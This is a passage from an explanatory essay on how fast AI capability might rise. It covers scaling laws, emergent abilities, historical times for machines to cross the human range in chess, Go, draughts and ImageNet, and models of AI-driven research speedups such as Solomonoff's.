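The second reply is that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level. This is a good argument against a jump, in which someone switches on hardware that had been sitting idle, but a weaker one against a quick climb. A developer that already uses every chip it can afford will be able to afford more next year, so it will still cross a fourfold range of compute in two doublings.

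The first reply seems the stronger because it directly concerns the slope. But it leaves the slope unknown, and the brain argument mainly shows that a small R is possible.

### The case for shallow returns

Yudkowsky also describes the opposing case, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle" and doesn't believe. On this view, a linear gain in performance on most interesting computer science tasks takes exponentially more computing power. The number of possibilities to search is vast, and researchers make the easy discoveries first. If so, a million copies of von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

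Chess shows where the exponential comes from. If there are ten possible moves at every turn, a program that looks four turns ahead has 10,000 lines of play to evaluate, and one that looks six turns ahead has a million. Two more turns of foresight cost a hundred times the computing power, which takes 2.9 years to arrive even at the pace of frontier training. (Good programs save effort by ignoring unpromising moves, but the number still grows exponentially.)

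Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of the fields they studied. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with:

- 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go
- an improvement of a third of a degree in three-day weather forecasts
- 6.7 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, in how well predicted protein shapes match real ones
- 43 percentage points in the oil company BP's drilling success rate

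Depending on the field, computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. These are correlations, and programs with more computing power also tend to be newer, so the slopes may partly reflect better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer chip.

Logarithmic returns can also be steep. If BP's line could run from 0% to 100%, it would take only 2.3 tenfold increases in compute, or a little over three years at fivefold annual growth. The protein line would need 15 tenfold increases, or 21 years. Both cases fit the description "exponential input for linear output", but they differ in how many doublings they need. BP also lost 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out, which is a small example of the fizzle argument.

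### Prediction error and skill

Much of the evidence on language models concerns *loss*, a measure of prediction error, rather than chess ratings or success at a job. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Around 2020, researchers found that average loss falls as a power law as models, datasets or compute grow. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that each law holds only if the other factors aren't limiting training. El Louadi took these smooth relationships, called *scaling laws*, as evidence against an intelligence explosion. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that the effect of scale on a closely related measure spans more than seven orders of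 magnitude.

Loss falls smoothly but slowly as training compute grows. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 90 times the training compute, which is 6.5 doublings, or 34 months at the rate frontier training compute is growing.

But the same shallow law can produce a much quicker rise in skill. If an answer is T tokens long and the model must get all of them right, its chance of success is about

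$$Q = e^{-LT}$$

where L is the avoidable loss per token. Because L is itself a power law in compute, this is the S-curve formula from earlier, with a K that grows with the length of the answer. Take an answer of 100 tokens and a loss of 0.05. The model succeeds 0.7% of the time. Halve the loss and it succeeds 8% of the time. Two more halvings bring it to 29% and then 54%. The formula treats mistakes on different tokens as independent, which real mistakes are not, but it shows how a slow, even decline in error can lift a skill from useless to passable.

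Researchers have more recently studied whether real skills are this orderly, and the results so far are mixed. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments and tested the models on twelve popular tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They fitted a formula to the smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, but by 5.6 on a set of school mathematics problems.

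In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study showed smooth, predictable improvement with scale. On some of the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, followed no trend or improved suddenly. These results can be reconciled with those of Krajewski's team, which chose well-established tests and kept the mix of data and the ratio of data to parameters fixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* stresses that realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental setup can change the shape of the curve. Skill seems to be a fairly regular function of compute when nothing else changes, but real AI companies are always changing other things as well.

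Whitfill and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, time horizon rose roughly as a power law, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and tests. The trend flattened somewhat at the high end. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other tests and don't consider the evidence decisive.

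Changes in method can steepen the curve even if compute keeps growing at the same rate. The steady rise of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, for example, began with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

Time horizons suggest something similar. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model in which a task consists of n steps, each of which independently fails with probability ε. The longest task that a system completes half the time is then

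$$n \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

so halving the error rate doubles the time horizon. If errors on tasks fell only as fast as the scaling law for loss implies, time horizons would double every 34 months. In fact they doubled every seven. Errors at work and errors in predicting text needn't fall together, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one can't read the pace of useful skill off the law for loss. The law would have given a forecast almost five times too slow.

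### Steep on which scale?

Felten's readers were right that linear gains in Elo can also count as exponential ones, because the rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, each player has a strength γ, and a player's expected score against an opponent is their share of the two players' combined strength:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_1+\gamma_2}, \qquad \text{Elo} = 400\,\log_{10}\gamma$$

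Each player's chance of winning is the same as if they held γ lottery tickets and a single draw decided the game. A gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute means that strength is proportional to compute raised to the power 242/400, or about 0.6. So what Thompson's team describes as linear gains from exponential computing is also a power law. For chess and Go, the contrast they draw with the power laws that economists usually assume comes from the choice of unit.

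Consider a program that gains 169 points a year and draws level with the world champion after four years.

| Years | Rating compared with the champion's | Strength as a multiple of the champion's | Expected score against the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −677 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 2 | −338 | 0.14 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | +338 | 7 | 87.5% |
| 8 | +677 | 49 | 98% |

For one program playing the same games, the response curve is a straight line when ability is measured by rating, an exponential when measured by strength, and an S-curve when measured by expected score.

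Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that general measures of AI have the same problem. Progress can show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another, and researchers seldom discuss which scale is more natural. Some scales reach infinity when nothing extraordinary has happened. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. Suppose a system gets 98% of its tasks right and improves by half a percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 50 to 67, then 100, then 200, and becomes infinite in the fourth month, when accuracy reaches 100%. A graph of this measure would look like an explosion, even though accuracy rose in a straight line.

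METR's time horizon is roughly this kind of measure because, under the formula 0.69/ε, it would be infinite if ε fell to zero. As Ord notes, an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark. It might still be worse than a human at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale aren't equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that a task's difficulty for AI barely depends on its length between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.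 But quick doublings between 2 and 30 minutes would be weak evidence about the speed of later doublings.

People still have reasons to choose one scale over another, because they use AI for particular things. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often. Her measure can't go above 100%, so better models eventually make little difference to her. The other wants to give the AI the longest job it can finish with tolerable reliability, and his measure has no upper limit. Even if they used the same models, they would disagree about whether progress was slowing down.

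### Abilities that appear suddenly

The choice of scale is also central to a dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They said one can't predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If emergent abilities were common, line 3 of the argument from hardware to slow takeoff would fail, because steady growth in compute would bring abrupt gains in ability.

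A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness comes from how researchers score answers. The usual test of addition gives a point only if every digit of the answer is right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, it gets a whole ten-digit answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. On a graph of whole answers, the ability to add therefore seems to appear suddenly. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers counted correct digits instead, scores rose gradually and predictably with model size.

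Their explanation has held up for some cases but not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who plotted abilities against loss instead of model size. On certain tasks, performance improved sharply only once loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained even when they used a continuous score.

Chance also affects how sudden a gain in ability looks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of the same small models, changing only the random numbers that set a model's starting point and the order of its data. It then tested whether the models could add longer numbers than they had practiced on. At many sizes, the copies split into a good group and a bad group, with few in between. Someone who trains one model of each size will see a sudden breakthrough if a small model lands in the bad group and the next one up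 lands in the good group. With other random numbers, the same sizes can show smooth improvement.

By late 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, and in models' internal representations during a single training run. It remains unclear which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in how a model works. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. One of its examples is again addition, where models improved sharply when people began prompting them to work step by step. That improvement was real, but it came from a new way of using the models rather than from more compute.

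Better scoring can make some otherwise surprising abilities predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a project that used small models to compare 25 collections of training data. Scores based on the probabilities that models gave to answers made results on five well-known tests more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the final compute. A developer who tracks such scores may be able to predict an ability well before anyone can use it.

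Even so, a jump that disappears under a finer score can matter a great deal in practice. A calculator that gets eight digits out of ten right, for example, is not useful. All-or-nothing scoring often accurately describes when a model becomes useful or dangerous, even though it may exaggerate how suddenly the model itself changes. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can reliably help someone reproduce a software vulnerability. Much of the harm may come once a model can do this at all, and further improvement may add comparatively little.

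Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time, so someone has to check everything it does. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. If the error rate halves every seven months, as the growth of time horizons suggests, the system goes from 99% to 99.9% in just under two years. The error rate falls steadily, but in those two years an employer could see the system go from a tool that needs constant supervision to a replacement for a worker.

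## How long machines have taken to cross the human range

On several tasks, machines have already gone from beginner level to the level of the best people. The best-documented crossings took between 3 and 49 years. This history is more direct evidence than brains or scaling laws, which don't precisely determine R, the compute ratio for the human range.

### Is the range narrow or wide?

Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of a narrow human range in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He writes that in everyday life, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He draws a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the line continuing far to the right. He puts the two humans close together because they have the same brain parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences,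 and are much closer to each other in design than either is to a chimpanzee.

Some people go further and infer from Yudkowsky's drawing that AI will take a long time to reach the level of the least able human, then very little time to pass the most able. The drawing alone can't support this because it is an illustration, not a measurement. Yudkowsky filled its right-hand side with planet-sized computers from science fiction, and admitted that fiction is not evidence.

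AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues the opposite, based on what people can do instead of how their brains are built. On most tasks, some people can barely perform at all, so the human range starts at the bottom of the scale, and it also extends far up. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts concedes that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain some of these gaps.

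AI Impacts also doubts that the similarity of human brains implies a narrow range of intelligence. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence even if brains were hard to improve. Similarly, a machine can be hard to design even though breaking a random part often makes it worse. A brain-dead person's brain can have much the same architecture as a healthy one, but that doesn't mean an engineer could easily get from the first to the second.

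If the range of human ability is narrow, machines should spend many years below the weakest humans, then pass the best ones soon after they pass the weakest. If it is wide, they should take a long time to cross it.

### The recorded crossings

For most of its cases, AI Impacts looked for three dates: when someone first wrote a program for the task, when a program reached beginner level, and when one matched the best humans at it.

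| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 4 years | About 38 years (1956–1994) |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years (1998–2018), to high professional level |
| Image classification | Over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015), untrained to trained |
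| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Began just below expert level | 10 or 20 years, from just below expert to expert |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017 as the end date because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May. By October a newer version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, so the date can't be far off. The start date is much less certain, because early programs seldom played in tournaments and so had no ratings. The evidence that they had passed beginner level by 1987 consists of informed guesses.

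Machines took about 38 years to cross the human range in English draughts, from about 1956 to 1994. In 1956, Arthur Samuel demonstrated his draughts program on television. Part of the evidence that it played decently is that a showing to IBM's shareholders reportedly raised the stock price by 15 points. In 1994, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Chinook never beat him. These dates come mostly from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* calls them somewhat unreliable.

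The 21 years that Korzekwa (2020) gives in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, a strategy video game in which players command armies in real time, are not a full crossing. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in 2018, but that player seems to have ranked about 13th in the year's main circuit. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more precisely than any human, and Korzekwa thinks they were mostly right (*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, 2019). The starting date for the 21 years depends on private conversations with people who write programs for the game.

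Image classification is the only case in which machines crossed the human range quickly. ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs, and a contestant gets five guesses at what each one shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. One expert annotator, who had practiced on a few hundred images, set the top of the range at 94.9%. The neural network AlexNet passed the untrained median in 2012 with 84.7%, and another network passed the annotator in 2015 with 95.5%.

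These marks are quite arbitrary. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project prompted by a question from AI Impacts, treats the annotator's score as *average* human performance and calls a program superhuman only when it makes half as many errors as the annotator. By its dates, machines still took only four years, from 2013 to 2017, to go from beginner to superhuman.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson says that the crossing took about ten years, but her dates span twenty, from 1996 to 2016. The first program caught 88% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 84% of healthy ones, while eye doctors averaged 82% and 95%. Google's 2016 program scored 97.5% and 93.4%. Both programs performed above beginner level, so whichever duration is right, it covers only the upper part of the human range.

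*AI Performance on Human Tasks* also covers poker. A program called Loki played limit Texas hold 'em better than the average person in 1997, and Cepheus became unbeatable at it 18 years later, in 2015. But unbeatable is a higher standard than superhuman, and Polaris, a program developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals.

In chess, Go, draughts and StarCraft, machines spent far more time inside the human range than below it, which supports AI Impacts' view. In image classification, they spent less time inside the range than below it. One likely reason for the difference is that a chess beginner and a world champion are separated by decades of training, whereas everyone who tries ImageNet has been recognizing objects since infancy. Yudkowsky's drawing compares brains, not training, so a wide range in chess is only weak evidence against it. AI Impacts itself suggests that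 general intelligence may behave differently from board games because training affects it less.

### Chess, worked through

Chess has the best data. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) defines the range as an Elo rating of 800, for a beginner, to 2,882, the highest any human has reached. Machines took 49 years to cross it. The roboticist Hans Moravec rated a 1957 program at about 800, apparently without giving a source, and in 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902 on a Swedish rating list. The crossing took 40 years if it ended in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating.

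To predict the crossing time from hardware alone, we need the rating gained per doubling of compute with the software held fixed. The historical figure of 73 points doesn't isolate this, because newer programs had better software as well as faster machines. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collects better measurements. In the 1970s the engineer Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other, differing only in how far ahead they looked. Each extra level of search added about 200 points and required about six times the speed, or 77 points per doubling. This rate held only for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and gains were smaller above that. Thompson and colleagues note that Deep Blue's designers expected 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, or 60 points per doubling.

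Using 60 points, crossing the range takes 2,082/60, or about 35 doublings. The computing power of chess programs grew by 38% a year, so it doubled every 2.15 years:

$$T = 35 \times 2.15 \approx 75 \text{ years}$$

The real crossing took 49 years, long enough for only 23 doublings. At 60 points each, these account for about 1,370 points, or two-thirds of the range. Software must have supplied most of the other third. The answer is sensitive to the gain per doubling:

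| Rating points per doubling | Doublings needed | Predicted crossing, hardware alone | Hardware's share of the actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 (Belle, below 2,000) | 27 | 58 years | 85% |
| 60 (Deep Blue's designers) | 35 | 75 years | 66% |
| 46 | 45 | 97 years | 50% |
| 30 | 69 | 149 years | 33% |

Grace attributes roughly half of the progress in chess to hardware, though she calls the estimates very noisy. That would imply about 46 points per doubling. She also estimates the effect of hardware from a 2008 change of test machines. After subtracting the effects of extra processor cores and a newer operating system, she attributes only 0 to 30 points to a doubling of processor speed. The last row uses the top of that range, 30 points.

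A later experiment also suggests that software played a large role. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading program. Good but affordable processors became about eight times as fast over those years, but the old version needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one. Faster hardware closed 30–50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list used. The experiment used very short games and covered a period when programs were already far better than people.

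The gains from hardware and software also can't simply be added together, because some of the better software was useful only once hardware had improved. Modern software on a 1994 PC can match Kasparov, but according to *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), its advantage over older software shrinks on still older machines, which are too slow to do much with any algorithm. Crediting half the progress to hardware and half to software is probably as good a summary as the evidence allows.

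Chess programs also improved smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump worth ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years and came partly from the switch to faster test machines. Progress continued after programs passed the top of the human range. The best rating on the Swedish list rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in 2020, an average of 47 points a year, compared with 42 while programs were crossing the human range.

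### Recent tests, and where people stand on them

AI has improved much faster on some recent tests. In July 2025, the best system scored about 5% on the newly launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

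That rise took 14 months, but it doesn't show how long AI took to cross the human range, because the two scores come without human scores for comparison. Most people would score zero on research-level mathematics, so AI had probably passed the bottom of the range before the tier existed. The top is harder to place. A leading number theorist might solve problems in number theory and few others, in which case AI could have overtaken every individual mathematician well before it reached 97.6%. If the top is instead defined by a team of specialists with plenty of time, it would be much higher.

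The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, has been rising by 14 points a year, but it also has no obvious score that corresponds to human performance. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra first with 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164. At the current pace, the index rises by two points in less than two months. The order varied by subject, with GPT-6 Astra holding the record of 170 in mathematics but trailing Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

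Epoch AI has also compared models with people more directly, by giving models real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, so a model can lead the index and still fall short of a competent person in an ordinary research job.

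METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that an AI completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who set those times are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. They start each task without background, as a freelancer or a new hire would, so somebody who already knew the project could work faster. For most tasks, METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded. This leaves out how often people fail, so a horizon of 16 hours doesn't show whether an AI is better than a weak programmer or an excellent one.

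In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks and concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential trend has continued on at least some tasks, and gives a doubling time of four months, compared with an average of seven from 2019 to 2025.

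The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which people are still ahead. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why some crossings were short

A crossing can be short because AI improves quickly or because the test covers only a small part of the human range. Converting scores to Elo points gives a rough way to tell these apart. In Elo, every factor of ten in the odds of winning corresponds to 400 points. The same conversion works for a test score if we treat each question as a game against an opponent of fixed strength.

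| | Width of the human range | AI's gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2006 | 2,082 points | 42 points |
| ImageNet, 2012–2015 | about 256 points | about 78 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 2025–2026 | unknown | about 990 points |

By this measure, AI improved only about twice as fast on ImageNet as in chess, but the range was an eighth as wide. AI therefore crossed the human range on ImageNet quickly mostly because of where AI Impacts placed the human marks. The conversion is crude, since some pictures are much harder than others, and this makes differences in skill look smaller than they are. Scores near 100% are also sensitive to one or two questions. Even so, AI has improved more than 20 times as fast on FrontierMath as in chess, and a narrow test can't explain that.

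Compute also grows faster now. Chess programs took more than two years to double their computing power, while the training compute of frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months, mostly because of higher spending. Spending mattered in the older cases too. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue had two decades earlier. Better chips account for a factor of 100, and DeepMind's use of more processors accounts for a factor of 75. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, but it took 20.

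Algorithms are also improving faster. If software contributed half of the progress in chess, it was equivalent to doubling compute about every 26 months. For image classification, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an earlier study in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, though the result depends on the benchmark and target score chosen. For language models, Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold gains a year, which implies a doubling about every seven months.

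At the current rate of progress in frontier language models, a range as wide as that of chess would take roughly 11 years to cross, instead of the 49 it took in chess. With hardware and software contributing equally, the chess crossing took about 46 doublings of effective compute, which for frontier language models now doubles every 2.9 months. The comparison is loose, because chess programs use their compute while playing and language models use much of theirs in training. But it suggests that even if AI Impacts is right that the human range is wide, machines could cross it in about a decade. A range half as wide, counted in doublings, would take between five and six years.

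### From one task to general ability

A crossing on one task shows that the best human performance is no barrier to machines there, and it gives an estimate of R for that task but not for intelligence as a whole. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but could not play draughts. *My Childhood Role Model* places all minds on one line, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that talk of intelligence growing exponentially relies on the same assumption. Without a single ranking of minds, it isn't clear what quantity is growing.

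The tasks with good records are also an unusual sample. Their clear scores let researchers track progress on them and let developers aim at them. Grace warned in 2013 that progress on well-defined measures tends to overstate the progress people care about. The bias may be stronger now, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. For instance, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks of this kind, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

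Unlike a chess program, the same language model attempts all of these tasks, so a better model can advance across many human ranges at once. It doesn't advance evenly, though. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Suppose that an AI's time horizon is 1,000 times longer on one task than on another, that both horizons double every four months, and that the human range covers the same horizons on both tasks. The AI is then about ten doublings, or 40 months, behind on the second task. If it takes a year to cross the human range on each task, more than four years pass between entering the range on the first and leaving it on the second. An AI can therefore take much longer to cross the human range in general ability than on any single task. How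 much this delays takeoff depends on which tasks come last and whether AI research is one of them.

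## What changes when AI does the research

If AI research is among the first tasks that AI masters, AI may master later tasks sooner than any past trend suggests. The crossing times calculated so far use the historical doubling time of effective compute, which comes almost entirely from years when people did the research. AI systems doing the research could shorten the doubling time by improving software while hardware stays on its usual trend, or by designing better chips and factories, which would steepen the hardware trend itself.

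The software route can start sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost immediately, while manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years. A smooth hardware trend is no evidence against the software route, because that route doesn't require the trend to change.

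### Moore's law and the engineers

Yudkowsky discussed the hardware route with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had drawn a graph of *Moore's law*, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip and, more loosely, of computing power per dollar. On the graph, a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, later a thousand, and later still a billion, all on the same line. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the line past the point where minds would have a billion times as much computing power as a human brain. Kurzweil treated the trend as fundamental and replied that machine superintelligence was exactly what would keep Moore's law going.

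Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backward, and that the pace of chip progress "should be a function of the engineers". He imagines engineers who think a million times as fast as people. For them, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing would pass in under 21 hours. If computing power still doubled every 18 months, as in Moore's law, they would spend 1.5 million years of thought on each doubling.

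Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them, though Yudkowsky warns against holding him to an impromptu answer. That would keep the exponential trend smooth, but only if the difficulty happened to rise sharply just as AI took over the research.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008), an earlier blog post with the same argument, made a stronger objection. Computers already help to design chips, and each generation of chips needs more of their help just to keep the doubling time from growing. Yudkowsky notes that Intel has invested exponentially more money and research hours in successive generations. The trend has therefore stayed steady because effort grew quickly as the work became harder. This supports Yudkowsky's
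 view that AI researchers would speed up progress, because if effort sets the pace, much more effort should quicken it. But some of the new effort would be needed just to maintain the current pace, so the gain could be much smaller than the increase in effort.

### Hanson's case for measured trends

Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's method because he distrusts the *inside view*, a forecast built from the details of how something might happen. He prefers the *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar things have gone before. In experiments, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture this year's trips. Hanson added that it is very easy to invent new mechanisms and theories, so one should first test them on familiar cases with plenty of data. No one can measure the "difficulty" of improving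 a chip the way they can count its transistors.

Hanson himself, however, projected a fast transition. He counted four past shifts to much faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he projected a fifth, which would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. Preferring measured trends doesn't determine which trend to extend. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky calls this problem "reference class tennis". Kurzweil compared the future with past progress in chips, Hanson compared it with past economic transitions, and an online commenter compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a 0% success rate.

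Yudkowsky's main reply uses the *Lucas critique* from economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between unemployment and inflation while the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the Fed accepted more inflation to push unemployment down further, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that an observed pattern may not hold when the behavior that produced it changes. Moore's law was observed while every engineer had a human brain running at the same speed, so machine engineers would be a change of this kind.

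Hanson has the stronger argument about numbers. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he could perhaps say "Things should speed up here", but not that a doubling time should be cut in half. He later conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. A speed-up could be 20% or a thousandfold. The Lucas critique is a reason to doubt that the old pace will continue, but we can't use it to estimate the new pace.

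### The Chicago reactor

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between a trend and its cause with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up at the University of Chicago on December 2, 1942. He doesn't claim that AI would behave like uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

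Fermi's team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod, six inches at a time. Each time, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Fermi, who understood the physics, then ordered the rod out another 12 inches and predicted that the level would keep climbing. Someone who had only the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before the team shut the reactor down.

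In this reaction k was only 1.0006, so it took more than a thousand generations of neutrons to double the level:

$$1.0006^n = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.0006} \approx 1{,}155$$

At two minutes per doubling, a generation took about a tenth of a second on average. It took that long because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. The reaction depended on these delayed neutrons, because k for the *prompt* neutrons, which come out at once, was only 0.9946. If k for the prompt neutrons alone had been 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

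Both curves are smooth exponentials with the same 0.06% gain per generation. They differ only in *generation time*, the time one round of the feedback takes. In AI research, one round is an AI improving its successor.

### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out what could happen if this time kept shrinking. As Ord presents his toy model, computing speed doubles every two years until AI programs take over the research behind it. The first doubling under AI still takes two years. But the AI researchers run on the new computers, so they now work twice as fast and finish the second doubling in one year. The third takes half a year, and so on:

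$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Computing speed becomes infinite after four calendar years, while the old trend would have raised it only fourfold in that time. Yet the researchers still experience two years per doubling, so the trend remains a steady exponential when measured in their time.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would become infinite. In the model, the tenth doubling takes 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes, but nobody could manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes, however fast its designers thought. Ord adds that Moore's law has needed more and more labor and capital to keep going, and that chips will eventually reach physical limits. Researchers use such models to describe the period before the models break down.

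The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed becomes infinite in this model only if the doubling times shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. If the second generation of machines is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so speed never becomes infinite. If the later generations are instead 4 times, 9 times, 16 times as fast as the first, and so on, the times add up to about 3.3 years, so speed becomes infinite after that time.

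### When growth speeds up and when it fades

Most models of AI improving itself use a more general equation. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how much work it gets out of a unit of compute. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

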